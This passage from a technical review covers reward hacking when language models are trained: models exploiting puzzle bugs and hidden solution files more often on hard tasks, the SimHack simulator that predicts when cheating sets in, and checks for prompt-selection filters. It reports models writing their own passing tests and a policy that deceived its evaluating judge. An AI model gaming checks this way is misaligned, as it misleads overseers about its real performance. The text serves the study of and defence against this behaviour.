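Models may also cheat most on difficult tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Each game had an exploitable bug and a hidden file containing the solution, and the software automatically recorded whether a model used either. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

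The study ran only ten games for each combination of model, game and level. It tested existing models without training them, so it doesn't show what training on hard prompts would teach them. The result still suggests a problem for pass-rate filters, because cheating raises the observed pass rate most on the hardest tasks and can make them look moderately difficult.

#### Predicting the effect of prompt order

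In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how the order of prompts affects cheating during training. Their main experiments use 992 medium and hard programming problems with a known loophole that lets the policy earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing it. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half the sampled answers cheat.

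SimHack is a small simulator that predicts this onset without running the training. For each problem it tracks the probability of a correct answer, a cheating one and any other kind. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks the problems that the planned curriculum would use.
2. It draws answers at random according to the current probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for all the problems, using effects estimated from earlier training runs. Rewarding a trick on one problem can therefore make it more common on others.

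Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely onset times. The researchers fitted the simulation to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset times in eight set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Predictions from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

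They then used the simulator to choose four promising curricula and tested them in real training. The baselines were random order, easy problems first, and problems where cheating was likely placed either early or late. On average, onset came 96.6% later with the chosen curricula than with the baselines. Before onset, the policies also solved slightly more problems honestly, a relative gain of 4.7%.

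Models began cheating earlier when training started with easy problems than with many of the other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when the policy has already found tricks and few honest solutions compete with them. This explanation is tentative, but it fits the finding that models cheat more on harder games.

Larger groups of answers also made the onset earlier. If a trick appears in one answer in 200, a group of 16 contains it 8% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 27% of the time. A trainer who enlarges the groups to find rare correct solutions will also find rare tricks more often.

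SimHack can identify individual problems where rewarding a trick spreads it most. A trainer couldn't find these problems from cheating rates alone, because they weren't simply the ones with the most cheating. However, the simulator needs a detector for the trick and earlier runs on the same pool of prompts. The experiments covered two known loopholes in programming, so we don't know how well the method would work for a subtle bias in a reward model.

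### A checking procedure

No single check catches all these errors, but a trainer can combine four before relying on a measure of difficulty.

1. **Centre the scores within each prompt.** Subtract each prompt's average reward and repeat the selection. Rules that use reward gaps or spreads within a prompt will choose the same prompts as before. If a rule's choices change, they depended on differences between prompts, which need separate evidence. Centring can discard real differences in difficulty, and it doesn't reveal wrong verdicts or false differences between answers to the same prompt.

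2. **Compare independent judges.** Have a second judge, preferably from another developer and trained on different data, score the same answers. Any difference in pass rate then comes from the judges and not from sampling. Inspect the prompts that only one judge would select. This misses mistakes that the judges share, and adding more judges may help little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

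3. **Get trusted labels on a random sample and on the selected prompts.** Ask experts to check accepted and rejected answers in both groups, and estimate the error rates separately. In the example of the lenient checker, the random sample would show a fault in 5% of prompts and the selected set in 21%. Small samples miss rare faults. If experts find none in 200 prompts, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. The labels also go out of date as the policy changes, so the trainer should repeat this check during training.

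4. **Test against random selection with a separate evaluator.** Train several policies on selected prompts and several on random ones, with the same total computing time, including the time spent on selection. Score them with people or a judge that took no part in selecting prompts or rewarding answers. Oh and colleagues' experiments show why this matters, since their training judge often preferred a collapsed policy's empty responses. The test shows whether selection helped but not why, and a short run may end before reward hacking begins. A separate judge can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with one AI judge whose answers also deceived the stronger judge used to evaluate it, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.
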